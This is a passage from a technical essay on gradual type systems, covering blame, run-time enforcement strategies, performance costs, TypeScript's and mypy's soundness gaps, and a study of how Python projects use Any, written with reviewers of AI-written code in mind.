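Leaving types out can have the same effect. *TypyBench* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed the types from 50 Python projects and asked language models to restore them. Llama-3-8B, a small model, left out about half of the types and averaged 187.5 checker errors per project, while GPT-4o left out about a tenth and averaged 366. By error count alone, the small model looks almost twice as good. Omission doesn't explain every difference, though, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out only 12% and averaged 127.1 errors, fewer than the projects had with their original types.

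The problem persists with newer tools. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) compared its own annotation tool, SALT, with the coding assistant Aider on 12 Python projects, using three language models. In total, Aider's annotations produced 3,971 type-checker alarms and SALT's produced 3,788, a difference of about 5%. But Aider used `Any`, Python's dynamic type, as the whole annotation 82.3% more often than SALT did. Not every `Any` was a failure, because the projects' developers had also written `Any` in a third of the places where Aider did and in about half of the places where SALT did.

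*Type Prediction With Program Decomposition and Fill-in-the-Type Training* (Cassano, Yee and colleagues, 2023) proposed a score for how much of a program has useful types. Each `any`, `Function` or missing type adds 0.5 points, while a descriptive type such as `number` adds none. The total is divided by the number of types and scaled to run from 0 to 1,000, where lower is better. Their tool generates several typed versions of a program and picks the one with the fewest errors, using the score only to break ties. A version that uses `any` everywhere and has no errors would therefore be chosen over a version with precise types and one error. That is the wrong order for a reviewer, because the one error may be the fault that the `any` version hides.

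A single `?` can hide a fault, yet in a program with 10,000 annotations it would barely change any average of this kind. A good score shows that the checker had types for most of the program, but a reviewer worried about a particular value still has to find out whether it passed through `?`.

### Why designers want this property

The designers of gradual languages deliberately made types easy to loosen. Yee and Guha cite Airbnb, where engineers took more than two years to add types to 6 million lines of JavaScript. During a project like that, the program has to keep working while only part of it has types. Tobin-Hochstadt and colleagues describe the aim as moving code over piece by piece while always being able to test and deploy it.

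The static guarantee makes this possible. Suppose the checker would accept some fully annotated version of an old program. Every partly annotated version leading up to it is less precise, so by the guarantee the checker accepts that too. Programmers can add the correct annotations in any order, and if an error appears, at least one annotation must differ from the final version. Without the guarantee, a correct annotation could cause an error that persists until several other places are annotated too. Siek and colleagues also want programmers to be able to remove types from fast-changing code without adding explicit casts.

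This is a good answer to the objection that the property is a design mistake, but it assumes that the programmer wants the checker's help. Siek and Taha let the programmer decide how much the checker examines, which suits someone looking for their own errors. When a reviewer uses the same checker to judge someone else's code, whoever wrote that code still makes that decision. The case for leniency is also weaker for new code, which doesn't have to be migrated from an untyped version. A reviewer can ask for precise types in a module that an AI system has just written while leaving the older code around it loosely typed.

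## Run-time checks: how sound gradual languages protect typed code

A gradual checker accepts `(λy:int. y) ((λx:?. x) true)`, although the outer function needs an integer and its argument is a boolean. In a sound gradual language, the boolean never reaches that function, because the compiler adds a cast wherever the checker accepted two different types as consistent. The cast checks the value when the program runs.

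### How the compiler inserts casts

Siek and colleagues write `e : σ ⇒ τ` for a cast of e from type σ to type τ. Each call in the source code has a label that records its position, and the casts for that call carry the same label. For every call, the compiler adds a cast from the argument's type to the function's input type. If the function itself has type `?`, the compiler also casts it to `? → ?`. Casts between identical types do nothing here, so the program below omits them. With label a for the inner call and b for the outer one, the example becomes:

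```
(λy:int. y) (((λx:?. x) (true : bool ⇒ᵃ ?)) : ? ⇒ᵇ int)
```

A cast to `?` attaches a tag with the value's type, and a cast from `?` reads the tag. The program runs as follows:

```
(λy:int. y) (((λx:?. x) (true : bool ⇒ᵃ ?)) : ? ⇒ᵇ int)
(λy:int. y) (true : bool ⇒ᵃ ? ⇒ᵇ int)
blame b
```

In the first step, the inner function returns the tagged boolean unchanged. In the second, cast b compares the value's tag, `bool`, with `int`, which the checker never did. They don't match, so the program halts and reports b, the position of the outer call. With 42 in place of `true`, the tags would match and the program would return 42.

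An author can remove this error too, by changing `y:int` to `y:?`. Cast b then has nothing to check, and the program returns `true`. The second half of the gradual guarantee covers how such changes affect running programs. Suppose the checker accepts two programs that differ only in how precise their annotations are. If the more precise program produces a value, the less precise one produces a matching value. If the less precise program produces a value, the more precise one either produces a matching value or stops with blame. Loosening types therefore never adds a run-time type error and sometimes removes one.

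Greenman, Dimoulas and Felleisen note that even a language without run-time checks can satisfy this guarantee. The guarantee describes how the dynamic type behaves, and a reviewer can't use it to judge how well a language enforces types.

### Why a function's type has to wait

A cast can check a boolean immediately by looking at its tag, but a function's type makes a claim about every possible call. Siek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Python program that estimates the slope of a curve. This is a slightly simplified version:

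```python
def fun(t):
    if t > 0:
        return t**3 - t - 1

def deriv(f: Callable[[float], float], x: float) -> float:
    rise = f(x + 0.01) - f(x - 0.01)
    return rise / 0.02

deriv(fun, 3.0)
deriv(fun, -3.0)
```

`Callable[[float], float]` is Python's notation for `float → float`, where a float is a number with a decimal point. `fun` has no annotations, so its type is `? → ?`. It returns a number if its input is positive. Otherwise, it ends without returning anything, so Python supplies the special value `None`.

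When the program passes `fun` to `deriv`, a full check would have to establish that `fun` returns a float for every float. No algorithm can do that for arbitrary code, because it would solve the halting problem. The cast therefore checks only that `fun` is a function and puts it in a wrapper. When `deriv` calls the wrapped function, this rule applies:

```
(f : σ₁→σ₂ ⇒ τ₁→τ₂) v   becomes   (f (v : τ₁ ⇒ σ₁)) : σ₂ ⇒ τ₂
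```

The wrapper casts the argument before passing it to `f` and casts the result before returning it. It casts the argument in the opposite direction, from τ₁ to σ₁, because the caller supplies a τ₁ and `f` takes a σ₁.

At 3.0, `deriv` calls `fun` with 3.01 and 2.99. Both results are floats, and the estimated slope is about 26. At -3.0, the first of the two calls goes wrong. With label c for the second call to `deriv`:

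```
(fun : ?→? ⇒ᶜ float→float) (-2.99)
(fun (-2.99 : float ⇒ᶜ ?)) : ? ⇒ᶜ float
None : NoneType ⇒ ? ⇒ᶜ float
blame c
```

The program halts inside `deriv`, which is precisely typed and not at fault. Blame c points the programmer to the call that passed in `fun`. Siek and colleagues take this technique from Findler and Felleisen's work on contracts, which are run-time checks on what a function receives and returns.

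If the program only estimated slopes at points well above zero, it could use `fun` for years without an error. A successful cast on a function therefore shows much less than a successful cast on a number.

### What the blame theorems promise

Siek and Taha's type safety theorem for the gradual calculus is ordinary soundness with blame as the allowed error. If `⊢ e : τ`, then e produces a value of type τ, stops with blame ℓ for some label ℓ, or runs forever. Siek and colleagues call the theorem unsatisfying because it allows type errors anywhere and doesn't identify which code might cause them.

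Their blame-subtyping theorem fills that gap. It states that a cast from a subtype to its supertype is never blamed. One type is a subtype of another if its values can safely stand in for values of the other. The cast from `bool` to `?` is safe in this sense, but the cast from `?` to `int` isn't. Casting a function of type `int → int` to `?` isn't safe either, since untyped code could then call it with a boolean.

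This lets a tool list the places where a type error could still occur, without running the program. In one of their examples, a typed function called `modinv` passes two integers to an untyped function, `gcd`, and splits the result into three parts. The casts on the integers can't fail, but the cast on the result can. If `gcd` declared its result type, `modinv` would be completely safe, even with `gcd`'s inputs untyped.

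The title of Wadler and Findler's 2009 paper, *Well-typed programs can't be blamed*, summarizes a theorem of this kind. Their calculus distinguishes positive blame, which falls on the code inside a cast, from negative blame, which falls on the code around it. In an example from their slides, a typed function takes another function and applies it twice, starting with 2. The result is 4 if the function passed in is untyped and adds 1, but if it is untyped and returns the character `'b'`, the program halts and blames it.

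The slogan means that when a check fails between more and less precisely typed code, the less precise side gets the blame. The failure can still stop the whole program, including the typed function, as it does in the slides. Typed code can also return wrong results without being blamed, as an `addFee` written with a minus sign would.

The type itself may also be wrong. *Complete Monitors for Gradual Types* (Greenman, Felleisen and Dimoulas, 2019) describes a typed module that declares types for a networking library that had been part of Racket for two decades. One declaration wrongly states that the library will pass a piece of text to a function supplied by the client, when the library actually passes a URL structure. Typed Racket, the typed version of the language, catches the mismatch and reports that the library broke its contract, but adds "assuming the contract is correct".

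If an AI system adds types to existing code, one wrong declaration can produce an error that blames the old code. A reviewer who takes the slogan literally will then look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Four ways to enforce a type

Casts with wrappers are one of four main strategies that Greenman, Dimoulas and Felleisen compare:

- Natural enforcement, as in Typed Racket, checks data completely when it enters typed code and wraps functions.
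- Transient enforcement, as in Reticulated Python, uses no wrappers. It checks only a value's outer shape, such as "is a pair", and repeats these checks throughout typed code, for instance when the code takes an item out of a pair.
- Concrete enforcement, as in the research language Nom, requires every value to carry a tag with its full type, so one look at the tag is enough.
- Erasure, as in Flow, TypeScript and ordinary Python, checks no types at run time.

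The first test program has a typed function `f` that expects an integer, and untyped code that calls `f(f)`. Typed Racket, Reticulated Python and Nom all halt with an error. In Flow, the call runs and returns a string because of JavaScript's `+`, which also produced the bill of 405.

The second program has a typed function that expects a pair of integers and uses the first one as a number. Untyped code passes it a pair whose first item is a string. Typed Racket inspects both items and rejects the pair as it enters typed code. Reticulated Python accepts the value because it is a pair, then raises an error when the function reads the first item. Nom can't express this program directly because it has no untyped pairs. In a similar Nom program, the untyped code supplies the wrong kind of pair, and Nom detects the mismatch from the pair's tag. Under erasure, no check would stop the string from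 reaching the arithmetic.

| Strategy | `f(f)`, where `f` expects an integer | A pair with a string where the type requires an integer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Halts | Halts when the pair enters typed code |
| Transient | Halts | Halts when typed code reads the string |
| Concrete | Halts | Halts on entry, but the programmer must declare each kind of pair |
| Erasure | Returns a string | No type check |

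Concrete enforcement looks best in this table, but it suits new programs better than old ones. Programmers must declare a separate pair type for every two types they want to combine, and must change existing untyped code before typed code can use its data.

Transient enforcement has a less obvious drawback. It raises no error if the typed function never reads the wrongly typed item, and *Gradual Type Theory* (New, Licata and Ahmed, 2018) shows how this can make a harmless-looking edit change a program's behavior. Transient enforcement accepts `(0, 1)` as a pair of strings until something takes the pair apart. A function that splits the pair and then returns 0 raises an error, while a function that just returns 0 succeeds. In an ordinary typed language the two functions are interchangeable, so a programmer could replace one with the other when tidying up.

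New and colleagues argue that an annotation should let people reason about the code that follows it. If `x` is definitely a number, a programmer can replace `0` with `x - x`. Under erasure that edit is unsafe, because `x` could be a function despite its annotation. For the same reason, a reviewer reading erased code can't rely on the declared type of anything that might hold an untyped value.

### Complete monitoring

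Type soundness mainly protects typed code and doesn't settle what happens when two untyped parts of a program communicate through a typed one. Greenman and colleagues give an example with `requests`, an untyped Python library that fetches web pages. A typed module declares that the library's `get` function takes an address and a pair of floats that set time limits. An untyped client calls the typed version with `(2, "zero")` as the time limits.

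Reticulated Python checks that the second argument is a pair. The typed module never accesses the pair's elements, so it passes the pair on to the library. Eventually the library uses `"zero"` as a number, and Python raises an error from somewhere in more than 2,000 lines of library code. The client violated a correct declaration, but the types don't help anyone discover this. Natural enforcement would have halted the program as the pair entered the typed module.

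A language has complete monitoring if run-time checks guard every channel between typed and untyped code, including channels that only come into existence while the program runs. The formal definition tracks which component of the program owns each value:

- If a check settles a value's type completely, as it can for a number, the receiver becomes the sole owner.
- If the receiver gets a wrapped function, it owns the wrapper, and the sender still owns the function inside.
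- If a value crosses without a complete check or a wrapper, sender and receiver own it jointly.

Complete monitoring holds if every part of the program has exactly one owner at every step. In the `requests` example, the client and the typed module both come to own the pair, so Reticulated Python does not satisfy complete monitoring. Greenman, in a summary of *Complete Monitors for Gradual Types*, notes the practical benefit that when a check fails in a language with complete monitoring, only the value or the type at that boundary can be at fault.

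The comparison by Greenman, Dimoulas and Felleisen comes out as follows. It leaves out concrete enforcement because of the restrictions on untyped code.

| | Natural | Transient | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typed expression's result matches | Its full type | The outer shape of its type | No particular type |
| Complete monitoring | Yes | No | No |
| Errors blame only relevant boundaries | Yes | No | They blame none |
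| Errors blame all relevant boundaries | Yes | No | No |
| Needs wrappers | Yes | No | No |

The first row shows why the word "sound" needs a qualifier. Under transient enforcement, an expression of type "pair of integers" is guaranteed to produce a pair, but the pair can contain anything. Under erasure, even the outer shape can be wrong. *A Spectrum of Type Soundness and Performance* (Greenman and Felleisen, 2018) gives an example of an expression declared as an integer that evaluates to the pair `(2, 2)`.

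Transient enforcement blames irrelevant boundaries because it keeps one shared record for each value. If several clients use the same library function and one of them causes an error, it blames them all. This may matter less in practice than in theory. Greenman, Dimoulas and Felleisen cite a study by Lazarek and colleagues that simulated thousands of debugging scenarios and found a smaller gap between natural and transient blame than expected.

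Whether natural or transient enforcement gives the stronger guarantee can depend on the type system. In *Gradually Typed Languages Should Be Vigilant!*, Gierczak, Menon and colleagues (2024) examine whether a language enforces every type that a value has acquired on its way through the program. They prove that natural enforcement does this for full types and transient enforcement doesn't. For a simpler type system that tracks only outer shapes, only transient enforcement does. A transient function checks the shape of its arguments whoever calls it, whereas natural enforcement relies on the compiler to insert checks at the right calls.

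### What the checks cost

Natural enforcement slows programs because it has to check every item in a list, each wrapper adds an extra step to every call made through it, and creating wrappers takes time and memory. A function that repeatedly crosses between typed and untyped code can collect wrappers without limit.

Takikawa and colleagues (2016), in *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?*, measured the slowdown from run-time checks in Typed Racket at every stage a programmer might pass through while adding types. They wrote a typed and an untyped version of each module in a program and ran every combination, which gave 2ⁿ configurations for n modules, or 64 for a six-module program. Some configurations ran more than 100 times slower than the untyped program, and programmers would have struggled to predict which ones. Takikawa and colleagues judged the slowdown intolerable and concluded that sound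 gradual typing was dead if other languages did as badly.

Several replies followed. In *Sound Gradual Typing: Only Mostly Dead*, Bauman, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2017) ran the benchmarks on Pycket, an experimental Racket compiler that optimises programs as they run. Pycket greatly reduced the overhead, though they acknowledge that performance problems remain. Greenman and Migeed (2018) applied Takikawa's method to Reticulated Python and found that transient checks made programs at most ten times slower. Vitousek, Siek and Chaudhuri (2019) measured slowdowns of up to sixfold on Python's standard implementation and designed an analysis that removes redundant checks.

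Natural checks slow a program most when many values cross between typed and untyped code, and a fully typed program may need hardly any. Transient checks run inside typed code, so programs tend to slow down as they gain types.

*Deep and Shallow Types for Gradual Languages* (Greenman, 2022) describes a version of Typed Racket that offers both "deep" types, which it enforces with natural checks, and "shallow" types, which it enforces with transient checks. A programmer can usually switch a module from one to the other by changing one line. For several benchmarks, this table gives the slowdown of the slowest configuration relative to the untyped program. In the last column, the programmer can choose deep or shallow types for each configuration.

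| Benchmark | Deep only | Shallow only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| dungeon | 15,000× | 5.0× | 3.2× |
| forth | 5,800× | 5.5× | 5.4× |
| zombie | 46× | 31× | 31× |
| lnm | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Median of all 21 | 16× | 4.2× | 3.0× |

Mixing deep and shallow modules within one program can reduce running time further. Switching a single module of MsgPack, a library for converting data, to shallow types cut the time for its test suite from 320 to 204 seconds. The zombie benchmark remains slow under every option. Its functions repeatedly cross module boundaries, which is slow with deep types. It also uses functions to imitate objects that exchange messages, which leads to many shape checks with shallow types.

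Deep types have drawbacks besides slowing programs down. They can halt a program that would have done no harm. In Greenman's example, a typed module shares a changeable storage cell under the type `Any`, which in Typed Racket is a supertype of everything, not a dynamic type. Deep enforcement stops untyped code from writing anything to the cell, while shallow enforcement allows it. Wrappers can also change what a program does. Siek and colleagues explain that a wrapped object and the original can look like different objects, so a test of whether they are the same may give the wrong answer. This caused numerous problems when researchers added types to existing Python libraries.

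*Compiling Gradual Types with Evidence* (Romero, Isla and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of programs compiled with its own compiler, GrEv, and with Grift, an established research compiler for a similar language. Because programmers can loosen individual annotations, a program has far too many configurations to test them all, so the study sampled ten for every type in the program, spread evenly from mostly untyped to mostly typed. On a program that finds prime numbers, Grift ranged from about 2 to 128 times slower than ordinary Racket, and GrEv from 5 to 9 times slower. GrEv was generally faster on partly typed programs and Grift on fully typed ones. With either compiler, a single annotation could still change the running time drastically.

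Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead leave some types out. Their tool, TypePycker, infers types for a Python program and then adds only those that should avoid slow casts. In Reticulated Python, 32 of 41 test programs ran faster with this selection than with all the inferred types, some more than five times faster. This helps a programmer who wants speed, but a reviewer gets a program with fewer declared types to check.

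Li and colleagues say that programmers can easily avoid the slowdown by removing all their type annotations. In a sound gradual language, then, anyone told to make a program faster has a legitimate reason to remove the checks that a reviewer relies on.

### When a halt comes too late

A gradual type checker guarantees soundness only when the run-time system enforces the types. The same code can pass the same checker and then run with full checks, shape checks or no checks. A reviewer who knows only that the code passed doesn't know which guarantee applies.

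Even with full checks, some type errors are found only when the program runs. A run without blame shows that the values in that run passed their checks, much as a passing test does, but a later run may receive a value that fails. New and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which typed code can rely on its annotations and needn't handle values of the wrong type, but the whole program may crash.

Halting is often better than continuing with a wrong value. If a web form sends `"40"` to `addFee` in the online shop, natural enforcement halts the program before it produces a bill for 405. The customer sees an error message and can try again, and the blame label shows the programmer where the string entered typed code. A halt is acceptable when the program has done nothing it can't undo and someone can restart it safely. It does even less harm during testing, before any customer is involved.

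The halt comes too late if the shop has already charged the customer's card but hasn't recorded the order. Restarting the program doesn't fix the missing record, and retrying the order may charge the card again. In software that controls a machine, stopping may itself be dangerous. Transient checks add another risk, because a pair with a string inside can pass through typed code into a database and cause an error weeks later in a different program.

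If the amount in the refund routine's bad call has the dynamic type, even a sound gradual language will not detect the mistake until the routine runs to process a refund. That happens only twice a year, and static checking was supposed to find the mistake before then.

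## Unchecked gaps in TypeScript and Python

If the shop runs on TypeScript, nothing checks the type of the refund amount even when the routine runs, because the compiler erases all types and produces ordinary JavaScript. Python keeps annotations in the running program, where other code can look them up, but it doesn't enforce them. Programmers use a separate static type checker, such as the widely used mypy, to check them before the program runs.

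### Why TypeScript's designers chose an unsound type system

TypeScript's published design goals include a non-goal to "apply a sound or 'provably correct' type system". The designers wanted to balance correctness against productivity. They also wanted the compiler to erase types completely, with no run-time overhead, which rules out the casts that a sound gradual language uses to check types at run time.

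*Understanding TypeScript* (Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen, 2014), a formal account written at Microsoft, gives the main reason for TypeScript's unsoundness. Programmers had already written a great deal of JavaScript, and TypeScript had to describe the popular libraries as they were. Some common patterns in those libraries are safe in practice, but the designers could only give them types by accepting unsound rules. TypeScript's *Soundness* page for programmers describes a trade-off between simplicity, usability and soundness, in which the language leans towards simplicity and usability.

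Bierman and colleagues say TypeScript's type system finds many bugs and supports editor features such as automatic completion, but may not be good enough where people need precise guarantees, such as in security. A reviewer who relies on the checker's results also needs precise guarantees.

### A bill for 1005

Suppose another company's server sends the online shop an order as JSON, a text format for exchanging data. The order contains the string `"100"` rather than the number `100`.

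```ts
const order = JSON.parse('{"total": "100"}');
const due: number = addFee(order.total);
console.log(due);   // prints 1005
```

The customer owes 105. TypeScript accepts the program by these steps:

1. TypeScript's own library declarations give the result of `JSON.parse` the type `any`, so `order` has type `any`.
2. Reading a property of an `any` value gives another `any`, so `order.total` has type `any`.
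3. `any` converts to every type, so `addFee` can take `order.total` as a number.
4. `addFee` returns a `number`, so `due` can be a `number`.

When the program runs, `due` holds the text `"1005"` despite its declaration. Siek and Taha's calculus would insert a cast at step 3 that halts the program. Bierman and colleagues prove that TypeScript's rule for which types can be assigned to which is equivalent to a form of consistency, so TypeScript has the static half of the theory but leaves out the casts.

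The fault may show up later or not at all. If the shop calls `due.toFixed(2)` to print two decimal places, the program crashes because strings have no such method. But `due * 2` gives 2010, since JavaScript converts text to a number when it multiplies. The result is wrong, but it is a number, so no later type check could detect the error.

Strict mode accepts all of this. According to TypeScript's *TSConfig Reference*, the `strict` setting turns on nine options. One of them, `noImplicitAny`, reports an error when the checker would fall back on `any` because it can't infer a type, so it doesn't flag the `any` that the library declares outright. Another replaces `any` with a safer type, but only for caught errors. The others cover problems such as missing values and properties that a class never sets.

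Programmers have complained about this declaration. alepee (2018), in *JSON.parse is not supposed to return any*, pointed out on GitHub that JSON can contain only a few kinds of value. The issue was closed with the label "Working as Intended". A month earlier, ThomasdenH (2018), in *Replace any by unknown in definition files*, had proposed using `unknown`, a type that accepts every value but makes the programmer check it before use. ThomasdenH expected the change to cause many errors in existing projects. Programmers who want this change can install an add-on from Total TypeScript.

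### A safe core with unsafe additions

Bierman and colleagues split a small version of TypeScript into a safe core and a set of unsafe additions. In the core, every type converts to `any`, but `any` doesn't convert to anything more specific, so step 3 above would fail. They prove a form of preservation for the core: if an expression of type T finishes, its result has a type assignable to T. They don't prove progress, and a program in the core can still fail by reading a property of `null`.

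The additions fall into three groups:

- assertions that give a value a more specific type without checking it
- conversions from `any` to every other type, and free use of `any` values in calls and lookups
- rules that let one object or function stand in for another when this isn't always safe

The analysis covers TypeScript 0.9.5 and leaves out generic types such as "array of T". Later versions have tightened some of the rules, but all three groups still exist.

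A reviewer can search the source code for assertions, but an unsafe substitution is harder to find because it can look exactly like a safe one.

### Escapes a reviewer can search for

Each of these calls passes a string to `addFee`, and TypeScript accepts all three:

```ts
const total: any = "100";
addFee(total);                    // the dynamic type

addFee("100" as any as number);   // type assertions

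// @ts-ignore
addFee("100");                    // an ignore comment
```

All three return `"1005"`. TypeScript rejects `"100" as number` because the types are unrelated, so the second call asserts to `any` first and then to `number`.

Assertions also have legitimate uses. In an example from Bierman and colleagues, the programmer knows that the function call `createShape("circle")` returns a circle, but the checker can't infer this, so the programmer asserts it. Java and C# would check the assertion at run time. TypeScript removes it, so if someone later breaks `createShape` and it returns a triangle, the error appears somewhere else.

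An ignore comment can hide more errors than its author intended. According to the TypeScript 2.6 release notes, `@ts-ignore` suppresses every error on the next line. If someone later edits that line and introduces a different error, the old comment hides that too.

The non-null mark, `!`, removes "missing" from the possible values of an expression:

```ts
const prices = new Map([["tea", 4]]);
addFee(prices.get("coffee")!);    // NaN
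```

The shop has no price for coffee, so the lookup returns `undefined`, JavaScript's usual value for something missing. The `!` stops strict mode from rejecting the call, so JavaScript adds 5 to `undefined` and gets `NaN` ("not a number"). `NaN` has type `number`, so the function's result matches its type even though its input didn't.

Library declarations are harder to judge. A TypeScript program can use a function written in JavaScript if someone declares its type:

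```ts
declare function readTotal(id: string): number;
```

The checker relies on this declaration and never compares it with the JavaScript. If the real function returns text, `addFee(readTotal("A17"))` produces a wrong bill. A reviewer can easily find the declaration but has to read the JavaScript to know whether it is true. Typed Racket would have checked the returned value and reported the mismatch.

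In the example of the order from the other company, searching the shop's three lines for `any` would miss the escape, because the word is in a declaration file that comes with TypeScript. To find it, a reviewer has to search the declarations as well, or use a tool that reports the type of every expression.

Python has close equivalents:

```python
from typing import cast

def add_fee(total: int) -> int:
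    return total + 5

add_fee(cast(int, "100"))
add_fee("100")  # type: ignore

def refund(order):
    return add_fee("100")
```

`cast` does nothing at run time except return the value. `refund` has no annotations, and mypy has long skipped the bodies of such functions by default, so it doesn't report the bad call. Searching for suspicious words won't find this gap, but a simple script can list functions without annotations.

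Each of these Python calls stops with an error when it runs, but the error comes from Python's `+`, not the annotation. If the function doubled the total instead, Python would repeat the text and return `"100100"`.

### Settings

A project's settings can also weaken the checker. Microsoft turned `strict` on by default in TypeScript 6.0 in March 2026 (Visual Studio Magazine, *TypeScript 6.0 Ships as Final JavaScript-Based Release, Clears Path for Go-Native 7.0*, 2026), and TypeScript 7.0, released in July, keeps that default (Microsoft, *Announcing TypeScript 7.0*, 2026).

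A project can override the default by turning `strict` off, or by leaving it on and turning off individual checks. With `strictNullChecks` off, for example, the coffee lookup passes without a `!`. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole settings file, because later lines may turn off some of the checks that `"strict": true` turns on.

Strict settings also leave the author free to write `any`. The *TSConfig Reference* has this example:

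```ts
function fn(s) {
  console.log(s.subtr(3));
}
fn(42);
```

`subtr` is a misspelling of `substr`, which numbers don't have anyway. With `noImplicitAny` on, the checker reports that `s` implicitly has type `any`. Changing `s` to `s: any` removes the error, but the program still crashes. With `s: string`, the checker reports both the misspelling and the call that passes a number. The setting helps even if the author chooses `s: any`, because the `any` is then in the source code, where a reviewer can find it.

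### Gaps built into TypeScript's rules

The next program declares every type precisely and contains no escapes:

```ts
const totals: number[] = [40];
const entries: (number | string)[] = totals;
entries.push("100");
for (const total of totals) {
  console.log(addFee(total));     // 45, then 1005
}
```

`number | string` means "a number or a string". The second line gives the same array a second name with a looser type, without copying it. Reading from the array under that name is safe, since every number is a number or a string, but writing to it is unsafe because the program can add a string while `totals` is still typed as an array of numbers. This treatment of arrays is called covariance. The safe core prevents it by requiring the types of an object's properties to match exactly.

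Methods have a similar gap:

```ts
interface Biller {
  bill(total: number | string): void;
}
const biller: Biller = {
  bill(total: number) { console.log(addFee(total)); }
};
biller.bill("100");               // prints 1005
```

If a `Biller` interface declares the method `bill(total: number | string): void`, TypeScript accepts an object whose `bill` method only handles numbers. It does so because method parameters are bivariant, which means it is enough for either parameter type to be assignable to the other. The strict option `strictFunctionTypes` requires a function to accept every argument its declared type allows, but it exempts methods. With that option on, the checker would reject the object if the interface declared `bill: (total: number | string) => void` instead. The compiled JavaScript would be identical, and few reviewers would notice the difference in punctuation.

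The two gaps are connected through `push`, the method that adds an item to an array. For an array of numbers, `push` accepts only numbers. Under the safe rule, it couldn't stand in for a method that also accepts strings, so the checker would reject the second line of the array program. According to the release notes for TypeScript 2.6, the designers exempted methods specifically to keep arrays and other generic types mostly covariant. They had also found many unsafe class hierarchies while developing the option, including some in the standard interface for web pages.

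Many programs use covariance safely. Bierman and colleagues describe a `Person` type that can eat anything and a `Vegetarian` type that eats only vegetables. Treating a `Vegetarian` as a `Person` is unsafe in general, but it causes no errors if the program only feeds each vegetarian the lunch they brought. A sound checker would have to reject such a program or require a more complex type.

Reading from an array by position is another gap:

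```ts
const prices: number[] = [10, 20, 30];
addFee(prices[7]);                // NaN
```

When code reads a position that doesn't exist in an array of numbers, JavaScript returns `undefined`, but TypeScript gives the expression the type `number`. Likewise, if a collection of named settings is typed as having a string for every name, TypeScript gives a lookup the type `string` even when the name doesn't exist.

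The `noUncheckedIndexedAccess` option adds `undefined` to the type of such lookups, but `strict` doesn't include it. haoqunjiang, a developer who proposed stricter settings for a project's templates, says the settings file that TypeScript generates for new projects has turned the option on since version 5.9. The same version of TypeScript can therefore accept `addFee(prices[7])` in one project and reject it in another, depending on how each project's settings file was created.

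There is a good reason to leave the option out of `strict`. Many programs loop over an array with a counter that stops at the last item, so every lookup is safe. The option would still add `undefined` to the type of each lookup, and programmers would have to add a check or write `prices[i]!`. The `!` would be easy to find, but a reviewer faced with hundreds of harmless ones could easily miss an unsafe one.

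TypeScript also has a gap in checking functions that receive a variable number of arguments. The *Soundness* page describes a function that generates some random numbers and passes them to a callback. TypeScript accepts a callback with two `number` parameters even if it will receive only one number. The second parameter is then `undefined`, although its type is `number`.

The soundness premise is therefore false for TypeScript even when the whole program has precise types, and banning `any`, assertions and ignore comments wouldn't make it true. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Bierman and colleagues say experience suggests the types are usually right, but they don't measure this. The programs above are also artificial, since a programmer has little reason to give an array of numbers a looser type and then add a string to it. However, the two steps could easily be in different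 files written by different people.

Mypy is stricter about two of these gaps. It rejects the Python version of the array program, and by default it rejects a method that accepts a narrower range of arguments than the method it overrides. A programmer who wants such a method has to write an ignore comment, and researchers can count those comments.

### How Python programmers use `Any`

Nsofor and Greenman counted those comments while investigating why programmers use `Any` (*Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type*, 2025). They chose 221 Python projects on GitHub that use mypy and have at least 250 stars. The projects contain 28,478 occurrences of `Any`.

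That figure may understate how much mypy leaves unchecked. The researchers also ran a mypy tool that extracts function types into separate files, and its output had 318,564 lines with `Any`. The paper doesn't explain how the two totals relate, but missing annotations probably account for much of the difference, because mypy treats an unannotated input as `Any`. The researchers removed duplicates and one common, uninteresting case, then looked for patterns in the remaining 41,447 lines.

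They did this partly by hand. One researcher read more than 5,000 annotations in 10 large projects, and the other sampled 92 annotations from 30 projects. They found eight patterns and wrote programs to count four of them:

| Pattern | Example | Count in the 221 projects |
|---|---|---|
| `Any` instead of a type variable | An equality function that takes two `Any` inputs | Not counted |
| Type variable without limits | A function that should add an item of matching type to a list, but accepts a number with a list of strings | 471 such variables |
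| `Any` instead of `Self` | A method that returns the object it belongs to | Not counted |
| Dictionary whose values have different types | A product record in which `"price"` leads to a number and other keys to other types | 6,831 function signatures |
| Ignored override error | A method that accepts less than the one it replaces | 652 comments |
| Wrapper function | A function that takes another function and returns a modified version | 906 functions |
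| `Any` for unneeded detail | A function that returns the last value in any dictionary | Not counted |
| No clear pattern | A function that always raises an error but declares its result as `Any` | Not counted |

A type variable stands for one type throughout a function's signature. A programmer can use one to declare that a function takes a list of some type and returns an item of that same type, whereas two uses of `Any` are unconnected. Type variables don't help in the second pattern, whose source contains no `Any`, because mypy finds a broader type that covers both strings and numbers and so accepts the mismatch.

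The 652 ignored override errors are the closest match to TypeScript's gap for methods. In one project, a general class for files has a `write` method that accepts two kinds of binary data, and a more specific class's `write` accepts only one. Code written for the general class can pass the other kind to the specific one, and mypy won't report an error. The researchers could find the original class for 146 of the comments, and in 118 of those (81%), the two methods had different argument types. They say these overrides may narrow the input unsafely, but that confirming this requires further analysis.

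According to Nsofor and Greenman, dictionaries with different types of values and wrapper functions are two of the patterns that require a more expressive checker. Python's ordinary dictionary type assigns one type to all values, so a programmer with mixed values may fall back on `Any`. A typical wrapper converts one input and passes the rest on unchanged, but the plain type "function to function" doesn't record that relationship.

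This may overstate the limits of the checker. Python's `TypedDict` gives each known key in a dictionary its own type, and `ParamSpec` lets a wrapper's type refer to the inputs of the function it wraps. Both would work for at least some of these programs. The programmers may not have known about them, may have written the code before they existed, or may have found them too much trouble. It is harder to give precise types to dictionaries whose keys become known only at run time.

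The researchers think tools that suggest better types would help with the patterns involving type variables, `Self` and unneeded detail. Mypy has supported `Self` since version 1.0, released in 2023, so programmers who used `Any` in its place could switch today. The function that always raises an error is even easier to fix, since Python has a type for functions that never return.

This is an early-stage study, partly meant to get feedback on its method. The researchers plan to extend it to about 79,000 projects, but first they need to make sure their programs count correctly. The existing counts are also indirect. A type variable without limits may do no harm, and the researchers identified the 906 wrappers by the shape of their code, without checking each one. The study covers only one version of each project, so it can't show whether an author tried a precise type first and gave up.

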